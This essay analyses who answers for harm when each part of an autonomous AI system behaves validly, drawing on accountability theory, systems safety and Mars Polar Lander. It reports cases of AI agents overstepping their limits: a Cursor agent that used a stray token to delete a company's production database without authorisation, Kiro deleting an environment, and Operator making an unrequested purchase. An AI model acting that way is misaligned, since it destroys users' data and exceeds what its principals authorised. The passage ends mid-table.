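# Who answers when every part of an autonomous AI system behaves validly and the outcome is harmful

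## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An autonomous AI system makes and carries out decisions without a person directing each step. It usually runs alongside people and other software, and together they can cause harm even when each follows its own rules. It is then unclear who should answer for the harm, because people usually look for a broken part or a careless person, and in these cases they find neither.

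In an invented case, the two-copy example, a firm keeps its customer data in two copies, A and B, on separate disks, so that it can restore one from the other. An AI planner handles routine maintenance and has scheduled copy B to be erased and rebuilt. Its rule is to start only if copy A is healthy. In the same minute, a human operator commands a separate maintenance tool to replace the disk that holds copy A, and the rule for that job is to start only if copy B is healthy. The planner checks A, the tool checks B, and each correctly finds the copy healthy. The planner then erases B while the tool wipes A's old disk and brings a blank one into service, so the firm has no copy left to restore from.

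Neither job would have done harm alone. Each check covered the other copy's current state but not work that was about to start on it. A shared lock, which lets only one such action run at a time, would have prevented the loss. If the planner had taken the lock, the operator's command would have waited until B was rebuilt, and the tool would have checked B only then.

Several parties contributed to this. A vendor wrote and sold the planner. The operator issued the command. An integrator, the party that joins components into one system, connected the planner and the maintenance tool to the same data. No rule required a shared lock, and the firm's head of operations approved running the system without one. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. At the time of the approval, the firm estimated that an overlap had a 2% chance of happening each year and would lose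 it $4 million, and that the lock would cost $30,000 a year.

### Component, plan, command and valid

A component is any part of a system that acts or decides. The planner, the maintenance tool and the operator are all components. The operator is included because the operator's command had to pass a check, as the planner's plan did. This does not imply that people and software have the same status.

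A plan is a sequence of steps chosen to reach a goal, here usually by an AI system. The planner's goal was a fresh copy B, and its steps were to check A, erase B and copy A's contents to B. A command is an instruction that makes a system act, and a person or software can issue one. A plan changes nothing until commands carry it out, so the planner was also issuing commands by the time B began to disappear. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) includes plans among the AI outputs it classes as "decisions", and puts an asterisk after the word to distinguish these outputs from human decisions. It marks a machine's actions and omissions in the same way.

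A component is valid, or behaves validly, when it passes the checks that apply to it. These checks usually come from a specification, a written statement of what the component must and must not do. Calling something valid means little without specifying whose checks it passed. The plan was valid under the vendor's rule for the planner, and the command was valid under the rule built into the maintenance tool. Nobody had written a check for the two together, so the pair was neither valid nor invalid. The data loss is a composition failure, which is harm that arises from a combination of components that each behaved validly.

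### Accountability

After the loss, it matters who can demand an explanation and from whom. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European public institutions, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

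Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would require only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Bad publicity counts as a sanction. The sanction need not happen, and it need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can expose a failure and leave others to act on it.

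If the firm publishes the planner's complete log the next morning, it has been transparent by this test, but nobody has yet been held to account, because no particular forum is questioning anyone. It would be accountability in the full sense if the board summoned the head of operations, asked why there was no lock, and could dismiss the person who approved its absence. Accountability concerns past conduct, but it can also change conduct beforehand. Bovens notes that actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies to avoid it, so a head of operations who foresaw such a meeting might have bought the lock.

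The board could also have summoned somebody else. Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. This is called the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor. It can start by blaming the person at the top and then work down the chain of command. It can hold any one member to account for the conduct of the whole organisation, which is quick and mostly unfair. Or it can judge individuals by what they themselves did, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate.

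That last approach does not fit the two-copy example well. The logs record who did what, to the minute, so there is nothing to unravel, but the two contributions that destroyed the data were each valid on their own. Treating the firm as a single actor avoids this problem and gives the customers someone to deal with, but it does not settle who inside the firm, or among its suppliers, should explain what happened.

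### Hart's senses of responsibility

People who argue over who was "responsible" for the lost data may also be using the word in different senses. In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses and illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer quotes and analyzes the story in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors judged him sane, and so responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). The courts found him criminally and civilly responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths (liability-responsibility, in its legal and moral forms). All four senses apply to the captain, but in the two-copy example no single party is responsible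 in all four senses.

Role-responsibility covers the duties that go with a position. Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. But he doubted that every small duty counts. Boxer reports that Hart's best guess was that "responsibility" fits duties that are fairly extensive and need care over a long period. Checking one copy before one job hardly fits that description, but keeping the two tools from jointly destroying the data does. That duty would most naturally fall to the integrator, who joined the tools, though it may have fallen to nobody. Porter and colleagues propose that a role-responsibility should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. They allow that an organisation may fail to assign one it needs,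 which is what happened here if the integrator's contract required only a working connection.

Causal responsibility is wider because it does not require a person. The captain blamed the winter storms, and storms can be responsible for a wreck in this sense. Porter and colleagues also do not require something to be the main cause, only one of the causes. The planner's erasure of B and the operator's command were both causes of the loss, and the approval to run without a lock was arguably a third.

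Liability-responsibility concerns who is open to punishment, to a duty to pay, or to blame. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, explains that Hart came to treat calling people responsible in this sense as saying that they meet a certain range of the conditions for liability, mostly psychological ones, and taking the rest as given. In the example, the firm is the most likely to have to compensate its customers, although it issued commands only through the people and software working for it. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, yet an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, and Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, accept that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally.

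Capacity-responsibility means having ordinary powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control. The operator, the head of operations and the people who work for the vendor and the integrator all have it. On the prevailing view, the planner lacks what moral or legal responsibility requires. Porter and colleagues observe that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and hold that such systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. They treat this more as a starting assumption than as a claim to prove. Other philosophers deny that AI systems are moral agents on the grounds that they lack consciousness, sentience or understanding. On this view, the planner can be a cause of the loss and can have tasks, but duties, liability and blame have to rest with people and institutions.

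If one person calls the operator responsible and another calls the firm responsible, both may therefore be right, one about cause and the other about liability. Mixing up the senses causes practical problems. Porter and colleagues cite guidance in which NHS England advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because it is so closely associated with blame. An investigator who followed that advice here would find it hard to describe what happened to the data.

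### Answerability

The customers are likely to ask first, "Why did you do that?" Gardner thinks this question is fundamental to the subject. In his view, what Hart called capacity-responsibility is basically the ability to answer for oneself by offering justifications and excuses. Someone who offers a justification claims that the action was right, all things considered. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that it was not, but gives good reasons for the fear, anger or confusion that led to it. Gardner holds that this ability would matter even in a world without trials, punishment or compensation.

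Someone is answerable for an action if it is appropriate to demand that they justify it. Being answerable does not imply being to blame. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, adopt the idea for engineering because they find the language of praise and blame too condemnatory for the field. Some risk always remains when a safety-critical AI system runs, and it may be unfair to blame developers who did all they could to reduce it. They can still be asked for their reasons, and whether they are to blame depends on those reasons.

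*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) illustrates this demand with an everyday case. You find your parked car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You should not blame me at once, but you can expect me to explain, and you can criticise me if I shrug and walk off. I might say that I swerved to avoid a small boy, or that my steering failed although I had looked after the car properly. Either explanation may clear me of blame, but both admit that I did the damage. If I say instead that an unforeseeable fit had left me unconscious at the wheel, I deny even that. Duff concludes that people must answer morally for harm they cause by blameless accident, and that liability to blame is a later step that a good answer can prevent.

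By that standard the operator owes the customers an answer and has a good one. The tool found copy B healthy, and nothing on the screen showed that the planner was about to erase it. In Duff's account, though, holding someone answerable for an apparent wrong means presuming them to blame until they explain themselves. Ryan and colleagues do not presume blame, which suits a system that runs with a known risk. The operator should be cleared of blame under either account.

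The head of operations has more to explain. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that people are answerable for whatever reflects their own evaluation of reasons, but should be criticised for it only if it also violates a moral norm. Running without a lock reflected a judgement that the protection was not worth having on the terms available. Smith recognises answerability as the only kind of responsibility, in reply to Shoemaker's article of the same name (2011), which treats it as one of three. Shoemaker's counterexamples are attitudes people may hold without or against reasons, such as a mother's love for a son who has become a serial killer. The decision about the lock was based on reasons, so the head of operations is answerable for it on both views.

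A person can be answerable even if nobody is in a position to ask. This is why Smith says that people are open to the demand "in principle", and it is how answerability differs from accountability as Bovens defines it. The customers may deserve an explanation from the head of operations but have no forum in which to get it, while the board has the forum but may never ask. The operator has already answered, and the planner is not something that can be called to answer. That leaves the questions of how to assign responsibility when no component was at fault and who should answer for risk acceptance, which is the decision to go ahead despite a remaining risk.

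## Why valid parts do not make a safe whole

Engineers knew of losses like the one in the two-copy example long before AI planners existed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many engineers confuse reliability with safety when they assume that a system will not have accidents if none of its parts fail.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which Leveson defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. Whether a part has failed depends on its requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

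A chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule but releases toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. Thomas (2018) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on landing at Warsaw in 1993. The software prevented the brakes and reverse thrusters from engaging until conditions such as a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels skimmed over the wet runway. The wheel brakes did not engage for four seconds, and the reverse thrusters did not engage for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

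A system can also be safe but unreliable. Engineers design some machines to stop in a harmless state when a part breaks, and operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not suit the circumstances. In the two-copy example, the data would have survived if the planner had crashed before it erased copy B. Greater reliability can make accidents worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

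Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for an accident that arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any of them. The components can be mechanical, digital, human or social. Composition failures are accidents of this kind. Leveson told MIT News that such accidents are increasing because of software. Engineers could test older electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove the design errors before use, so only broken parts and operator mistakes caused accidents. They cannot do this for systems that contain a lot of software.

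Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. Benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment measure a model, which is one component of a larger system. They consider good scores necessary for responsible design, but not enough to show that the people, software and organisations around the model will use it without harm.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's main example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared on arrival at Mars in December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the review board nevertheless had little doubt that the engines had shut down too early.

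The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to signal contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software would cut them as soon as one leg signalled contact. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the movement usually made the sensors give a brief false signal. JPL reconstructed what probably happened next:

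1. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two "touchdown" readings in a row set a stored marker for that leg to true. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always had this effect, and one of between 10 and 20 milliseconds sometimes did.
2. The false signal ended and the sensor correctly read "no touchdown" again, but the software did not reset the marker.
3. About a minute later, the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres above the surface. The software then tested the sensors and would have ignored any that still read "touchdown". The false signal was long over, so the sensor passed.
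4. The marker was true, the sensor had passed its test and the lander was low enough for the software to act on touchdown signals. The software shut down the engines.
5. The lander, which was already descending at about 13 metres per second, fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at 20 to 22 metres per second.

One more line of code that reset the marker before each reading would have prevented this. Engineers added that line to the software for a lander planned for 2001.

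The original software probably lacked that line because engineers left one of the whole system's touchdown requirements out of the software specification, though they carried over all the others. Under the omitted requirement, the software was not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure engineers later raised to 40. They intended this rule to guard against faulty sensors and false signals, but they mentioned neither in it. The omission was dangerous because the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. Another requirement had it start reading them before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant. That requirement was also a precaution, based on problems in earlier missions.

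Testing the software alone could not reveal the problem, because engineers based those tests on the specification that lacked the requirement. They simulated a sensor stuck permanently on "touchdown", and the software correctly ignored it, which gave them some confidence in the design. A June 1997 test of the legs alone showed the false signals, but these were normal for the legs. Two weeks later, reviewers examined the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals.

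A test of legs and software together might have exposed the problem, and engineers ran one in June 1998. But the sensors were miswired because of an error in a wiring drawing, so the software received no signal from them. The engineers corrected the wiring and confirmed that the sensors responded when technicians pushed up on the footpads, but they did not unfold the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the design and testing satisfied them. The flaw emerged only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed a "touchdown" button too soon, released it, and was surprised that the engines still shut down early.

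Leveson writes that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified. The software did meet its own specification, but it broke a requirement for the whole system that was never included in that specification. It was therefore valid by the checks its programmers had, but not by those the system's designers had intended.

### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). For example, a camera may work as its maker intended and still not show a pedestrian clearly in low sun. The standard defines safety of the intended functionality as "the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can be in the specification of what the whole vehicle should do, or in the specification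 or performance of its electrical and electronic elements. A 2019 version of the standard also includes hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse and excludes faults, which a separate series, ISO 26262, covers.

A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 cannot dismiss a hazard by showing that every part met its specification, because the specification may be the source. If the standard applied to databases, the lack of a rule requiring a lock would be an insufficiency of specification. The standard does not require eliminating all risk, so someone has to judge which risks are unreasonable. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025.

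### Four kinds of unsafe control action

Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous interactions before they cause a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts first decide which losses and hazards to prevent, then diagram which components control which others and what information each receives. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. Finally, they work out how each unsafe control action could occur.

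Context is essential to the definition, because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table's middle column gives the handbook's examples for an aircraft's automatic brakes. The last column applies the same four ways to the two-copy example, where the hazard is that no healthy copy of the data remains.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Automatic brakes | Two-copy example |
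|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The system does not brake on landing | Nothing tells the maintenance tool to wait while the planner rebuilds B |
| A command causes a hazard | The system brakes during a normal take-off | The planner erases B while the tool is replacing A's disk |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system brakes too late after touchdown | The tool replaces A's disk before the planner has finished rebuilding B |
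| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | The planner stops copying to B before the copy is complete |

The early stop in the last row did not happen in the example, but analysts would still have to consider it, because an incomplete copy might pass the tool's health check. That row is the only one they could have written by studying the planner alone. The other three rows describe the actual loss, and each involves both jobs.

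The *STPA Handbook* also describes the arrangement that made the loss possible, in which two controllers act on the same process without communicating. One advantage is that any of several operators can stop a dangerous operation immediately, without going through a chain of command. But controllers are also more likely to make assumptions about each other's actions, and the arrangement can leave nobody clearly responsible for the result. Putting one controller above the other makes their responsibilities clearer but can slow the response. A shared lock would have been a smaller change, because it would have left both controllers in place.

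Analysts also list each controller's responsibilities and look for gaps. In the two-copy example, they would have found that neither controller was responsible for ensuring that at least one copy survived. But they would have found this only if they had put the planner and the maintenance tool in the same diagram, and someone has to decide what the diagram includes.

### Where composition failures come from

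Composition failures have at least five sources: conflicting assumptions, checks that go stale, missing requirements, small effects that add up, and components that belong to different organisations. One accident can involve several of them.

Conflicting assumptions are common where people and machines share a task. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes the human and the machine as running separate decision loops, each observing, deciding and acting at its own speed. The operator's intentions can then conflict with the machine's goals. Each may also rely on the other to prevent a loss. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that the software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was designed on the assumption that the human operator would intervene.

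Such assumptions can also conflict without any AI. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. According to Leveson, the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so he had to assume they were shut. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had gone to the wheelhouse early and left the doors to the assistant boatswain, who was asleep in his cabin. The loading ramp did not suit the ship, so the crew had lowered the bow by filling the forward ballast tanks. The car deck had no dividers to stop water from spreading. A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open, so the open doors alone do not explain the loss. In Leveson's account, the people responsible for the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made sensible decisions with the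 information they had, but did not know how those decisions would combine. The disaster was not purely a composition failure, because the assistant boatswain slept through his task.

A check becomes out of date if the world changes before the action that relies on it. The planner correctly found copy A healthy, but A was about to disappear. Mars Polar Lander had the opposite problem, since the health test at 40 metres was up to date but allowed the software to use a marker that was a minute old. Checking more often shortens the time in which a change can go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it. A lock prevents the change until the action is finished.

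A requirement can be missing because someone lost it, as with the lander, or because nobody wrote it, as in the two-copy example. An unwritten requirement is easy to overlook when each component has its own thorough specification. For example, someone who gives a coding agent access to a live database may specify what it should build without mentioning what it must not delete.

Small effects can add up even when each is within its limits. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Each step could pass a check that tolerates a 1% error rate, yet the whole task would fail almost one time in five. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note that early errors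 compound over later steps when an agent makes long plans that it cannot check with certainty. Software development suits agents better, because tests reveal many errors quickly.

Effects can also grow as they pass from one component to the next. Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the input keep altering its recommendations, a controller may start to ignore them or follow them without understanding them. A second unstable component further along can amplify the problem, while one that responds only to larger changes can dampen it. They offer a method and an invented example, but no data on how often this happens. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that research on single models underestimates both the abilities and the risks of agents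 that interact with people and each other. This is also a position paper, so it gives reasons to look for such effects but cannot show how large they are.

When components belong to different organisations, no single organisation may be able to prevent the loss. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The two-copy example belongs to the first and simplest situation, since the firm controlled both tools and could have imposed a lock. If a hosting company had instead managed copy A with its own agent, the firm would have needed that company to agree to a lock, and each could truthfully say that its own agent had followed the rules. If the firm's agent had depended on data from unknown agents on the open internet, the firm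 might have had nobody to make an agreement with. Reid and colleagues do not measure how common such failures are, but they do consider who is in a position to act on each risk, and for some risks no existing body is.

### The incomplete-specification objection

A sceptic might say that these cases are nothing special. If every part was valid and the whole did harm, the specification was incomplete. People write specifications, so somebody made a mistake, and investigators have looked for it in the wrong place.

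The history of Mars Polar Lander supports the sceptic. JPL called the flaw a software error and traced it to three omissions: a requirement engineers did not copy, a test they did not repeat, and results that the people working on the legs may not have passed on. Leveson allows that people make such mistakes, but in her theory they lie in the design of the system rather than in a component, and she calls them system design errors.

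Kroll and colleagues argue that people often knew of the hazards behind a disaster and did not act, and they reject the idea that disasters usually result from unforeseeable interactions. One of their cases is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and pilots did not know about the differences. Fatal accidents followed. An account that cited only the subsystem's good record in the tanker would leave out Boeing's part in those accidents.

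The usual reply is that nobody can write a complete specification for a system that works in an open environment, where people, software and circumstances keep changing. As Kroll and colleagues point out, testing against a specification shows that a component behaves correctly under the conditions its designers thought of. Nobody can list all the components of an open system, and even a closed system can have too many conditions to test. Ten components with ten possible states each can be in ten billion combinations. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 300 years, without considering the order or timing of the components' actions.

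If no specification can be complete, then leaving one incomplete is not in itself a mistake. After almost any accident, someone can think of a rule that would have prevented it, so the charge of an incomplete specification applies to careful and careless designers alike. To show that somebody erred, the sceptic has to show that they should have included the missing rule, given what they knew or could reasonably have found out.

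Designers should often have prevented an accident even if they did not foresee it, because they can guard against accidents without predicting each one. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect each other quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic. They accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink it. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake whatever its cause. A third copy that neither tool could reach would have protected the firm in the same way, even if nobody had imagined this particular pair of jobs.

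The objection therefore holds where someone knew of the danger, where a reasonable analysis would have revealed it, or where a general safeguard was available and not too burdensome. It holds for Mars Polar Lander, where engineers had seen the false signals more than two years before the landing. Even there, it does not show that any one person erred, because the people who knew about the legs and the people who knew about the software each had only part of the information. The objection is weakest where agents of unconnected organisations interact and nobody could have known what the others would do, although whoever sent an agent there can still be asked why they thought it was safe enough.

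In the two-copy example, the specification was incomplete, although the firm had estimated the risk and the head of operations had accepted it. If accepting it was a mistake, it was a mistake of judgement, and checking the planner or the tool would not have found it.

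## Valid by whose standard: permission, authorisation and purpose

In the two-copy example, the planner and the maintenance tool each counted as valid because they had passed a check. But someone who calls an action valid may mean that it is well formed, that a credential permits it, that the person in charge authorised it, that it serves its purpose, or that it is safe. An action can meet some of these standards and fail others. Much of the public argument after two accidents with AI coding tools, one at a small software company and one at Amazon, depended on which standard each side had in mind.

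### Five standards

An action is well formed if the software that receives it can read it as a complete instruction. For example, a request to delete a database must name the database in the expected format. Anyone can write such a request, including someone with no right to send it.

Permission is what a credential or access rule technically allows. A credential can be a password, a key card or a token (a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password). If a former employee sends a well-formed deletion request with an expired token, the software rejects it.

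Authorisation is what the person or body in charge granted. Permission often extends further, because it is easier to grant broad access than to set separate limits for each task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen and charged about $31 to the journalist's card. It had the technical means to pay, but the journalist had asked only for information.

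An authorised action can still defeat the purpose it was meant to serve. To update a website, the engineer Alexey Grigorev authorised Claude Code, a coding tool made by the AI company Anthropic, to carry out changes from start to finish. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the tool unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from the hosting company.

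One could object that Grigorev never authorised that particular deletion. Authorisation can cover a single action or a class of actions, and people who delegate work to an agent usually authorise a class. They save time by not approving each step, so they cannot later say that they approved or forbade a given step.

An action can also serve its purpose and still be unsafe. In the two-copy example, the operator wanted a new disk for copy A and was entitled to order one, and the tool installed it. The command met the other four standards but helped destroy the data. The command's safety depended on what the planner was doing at the same moment, as is typical of component interaction accidents.

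An action can fail one of these standards and still meet a later one. An engineer who borrows a colleague's login to stop a runaway program may do something useful and safe without any authorisation. The standards also differ in how easily software can test them. Software can compare a request with a format and a list of access rights, but authorisation and purpose depend on what somebody meant, and safety depends on the state of the whole system. An automatic check therefore usually covers only form and permission, and people may wrongly take a pass as evidence that the action meets the other standards too. Judging each step correctly would still not be enough. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that individually authorised steps can together breach an overall policy even when no single step is faulty.

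### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database, the live one on which PocketOS's customers depended. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence:

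1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing software away from live data. It came across a credential that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's term for a storage area.
2. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
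4. The volume held the production database. The data and its backups disappeared together, in nine seconds.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed, according to Information Age.

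A few days after the deletion, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that "the request was authenticated, and our API honored it", as it would have honoured a request from a person's command line or an automated script. Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, had always performed the actions requested by programs that proved they held a valid token. By that specification, nothing went wrong at Railway. Yet when Crane first complained, Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

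Abdelwahab did not claim that PocketOS had authorised the deletion. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that the token gave it the power to do so. They disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that Railway gave no warning and that every token effectively had full control. Abdelwahab replied that users could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment within a project, but conceded that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. The easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

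Even the narrower tokens might not have fully addressed Crane's complaint. As Abdelwahab describes them, they are limited in where they work, but Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do. A token for changing a live service's domains has to work in the live environment, so unless Railway also restricted it to changing domains, it might have been able to delete the live database.

#### The rules the agent broke

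When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a text listing the rules it had broken. One was never to guess, but the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Another prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent arguably kept to the letter of that rule. But whoever wrote it can hardly have meant to prohibit losing some code while allowing a company's data to be lost, and the agent's text also described the deletion as a breach. Crane wrote that these rules matched both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's rules for the project.

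Crane called the text a confession, which gives it too much weight as evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action that does not describe what led to it. But the breach of authorisation does not depend on the text, because both companies agree that nobody asked for the deletion.

The rules were written instructions to the model about what PocketOS allowed, while the token determined what Railway's interface would do. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are only advisory, and that real limits have to be in the tokens and the interface. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from other incidents that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still violate the prohibition.

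Neither company used the five standards by name, but most of their statements fit one of them:

| Standard | Abdelwahab, for Railway | Crane, for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | Met: the interface accepted the request as it would any other | Not disputed |
| Permitted | Met: the token had account-wide access, more than the work required | Met, but a token made for domains should not have had this power |
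| Authorised | Not met: nobody told the agent to delete a database | Not met: the agent acted on its own initiative and broke its rules |
| Serves the purpose | Not met: the agent's interpretation of its task had drifted | Not met: the task was routine work in staging |
| Safe | Not met: the deletion took effect at once, with no way to undo it | Not met: there was no confirmation step, and the backups were in the same volume |
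| Held responsible | Nobody by name; pointed to the agent's decision and to weaknesses in Railway's own design | Cursor and Railway; left the responsibility of the model for another time |

Some readers of Crane's post blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Both could be right, because the critics were talking about permission and Crane about authorisation. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, but had not told the agent to use it and, according to Crane, did not know how powerful it was. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, largely sided with the critics. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, he called the deletion a predictable failure of access control, made possible by an agent with too few constraints.

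Railway then changed its interface so that a deletion takes effect only after 48 hours and the customer can cancel it in the meantime. Its website had already offered this delay to people who deleted a volume by hand. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would review how users create tokens. An agent with a powerful token can still send a deletion request that nobody authorised, and the interface will still accept it, but the customer now has two days to notice and cancel it.

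The agent broke the rules of its user, PocketOS, so this is not a pure composition failure, even though Railway's interface followed Railway's own rules. But the agent's fault does not explain why a single mistaken request could delete both the data and the backups stored beside it.

### The Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool called Kiro had caused an outage the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon uses Kiro internally and also sells it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro reportedly decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13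 hours.

The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not have to get it. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. As TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon neither confirmed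 nor denied in the rebuttal that Kiro had deleted an environment.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to another of Amazon's AI tools. In a statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. If so, there was a second event, but the newspaper was wrong about which part of the company it affected.

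| Standard | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Permitted | Met: Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer | Met, but only because of a misconfigured role |
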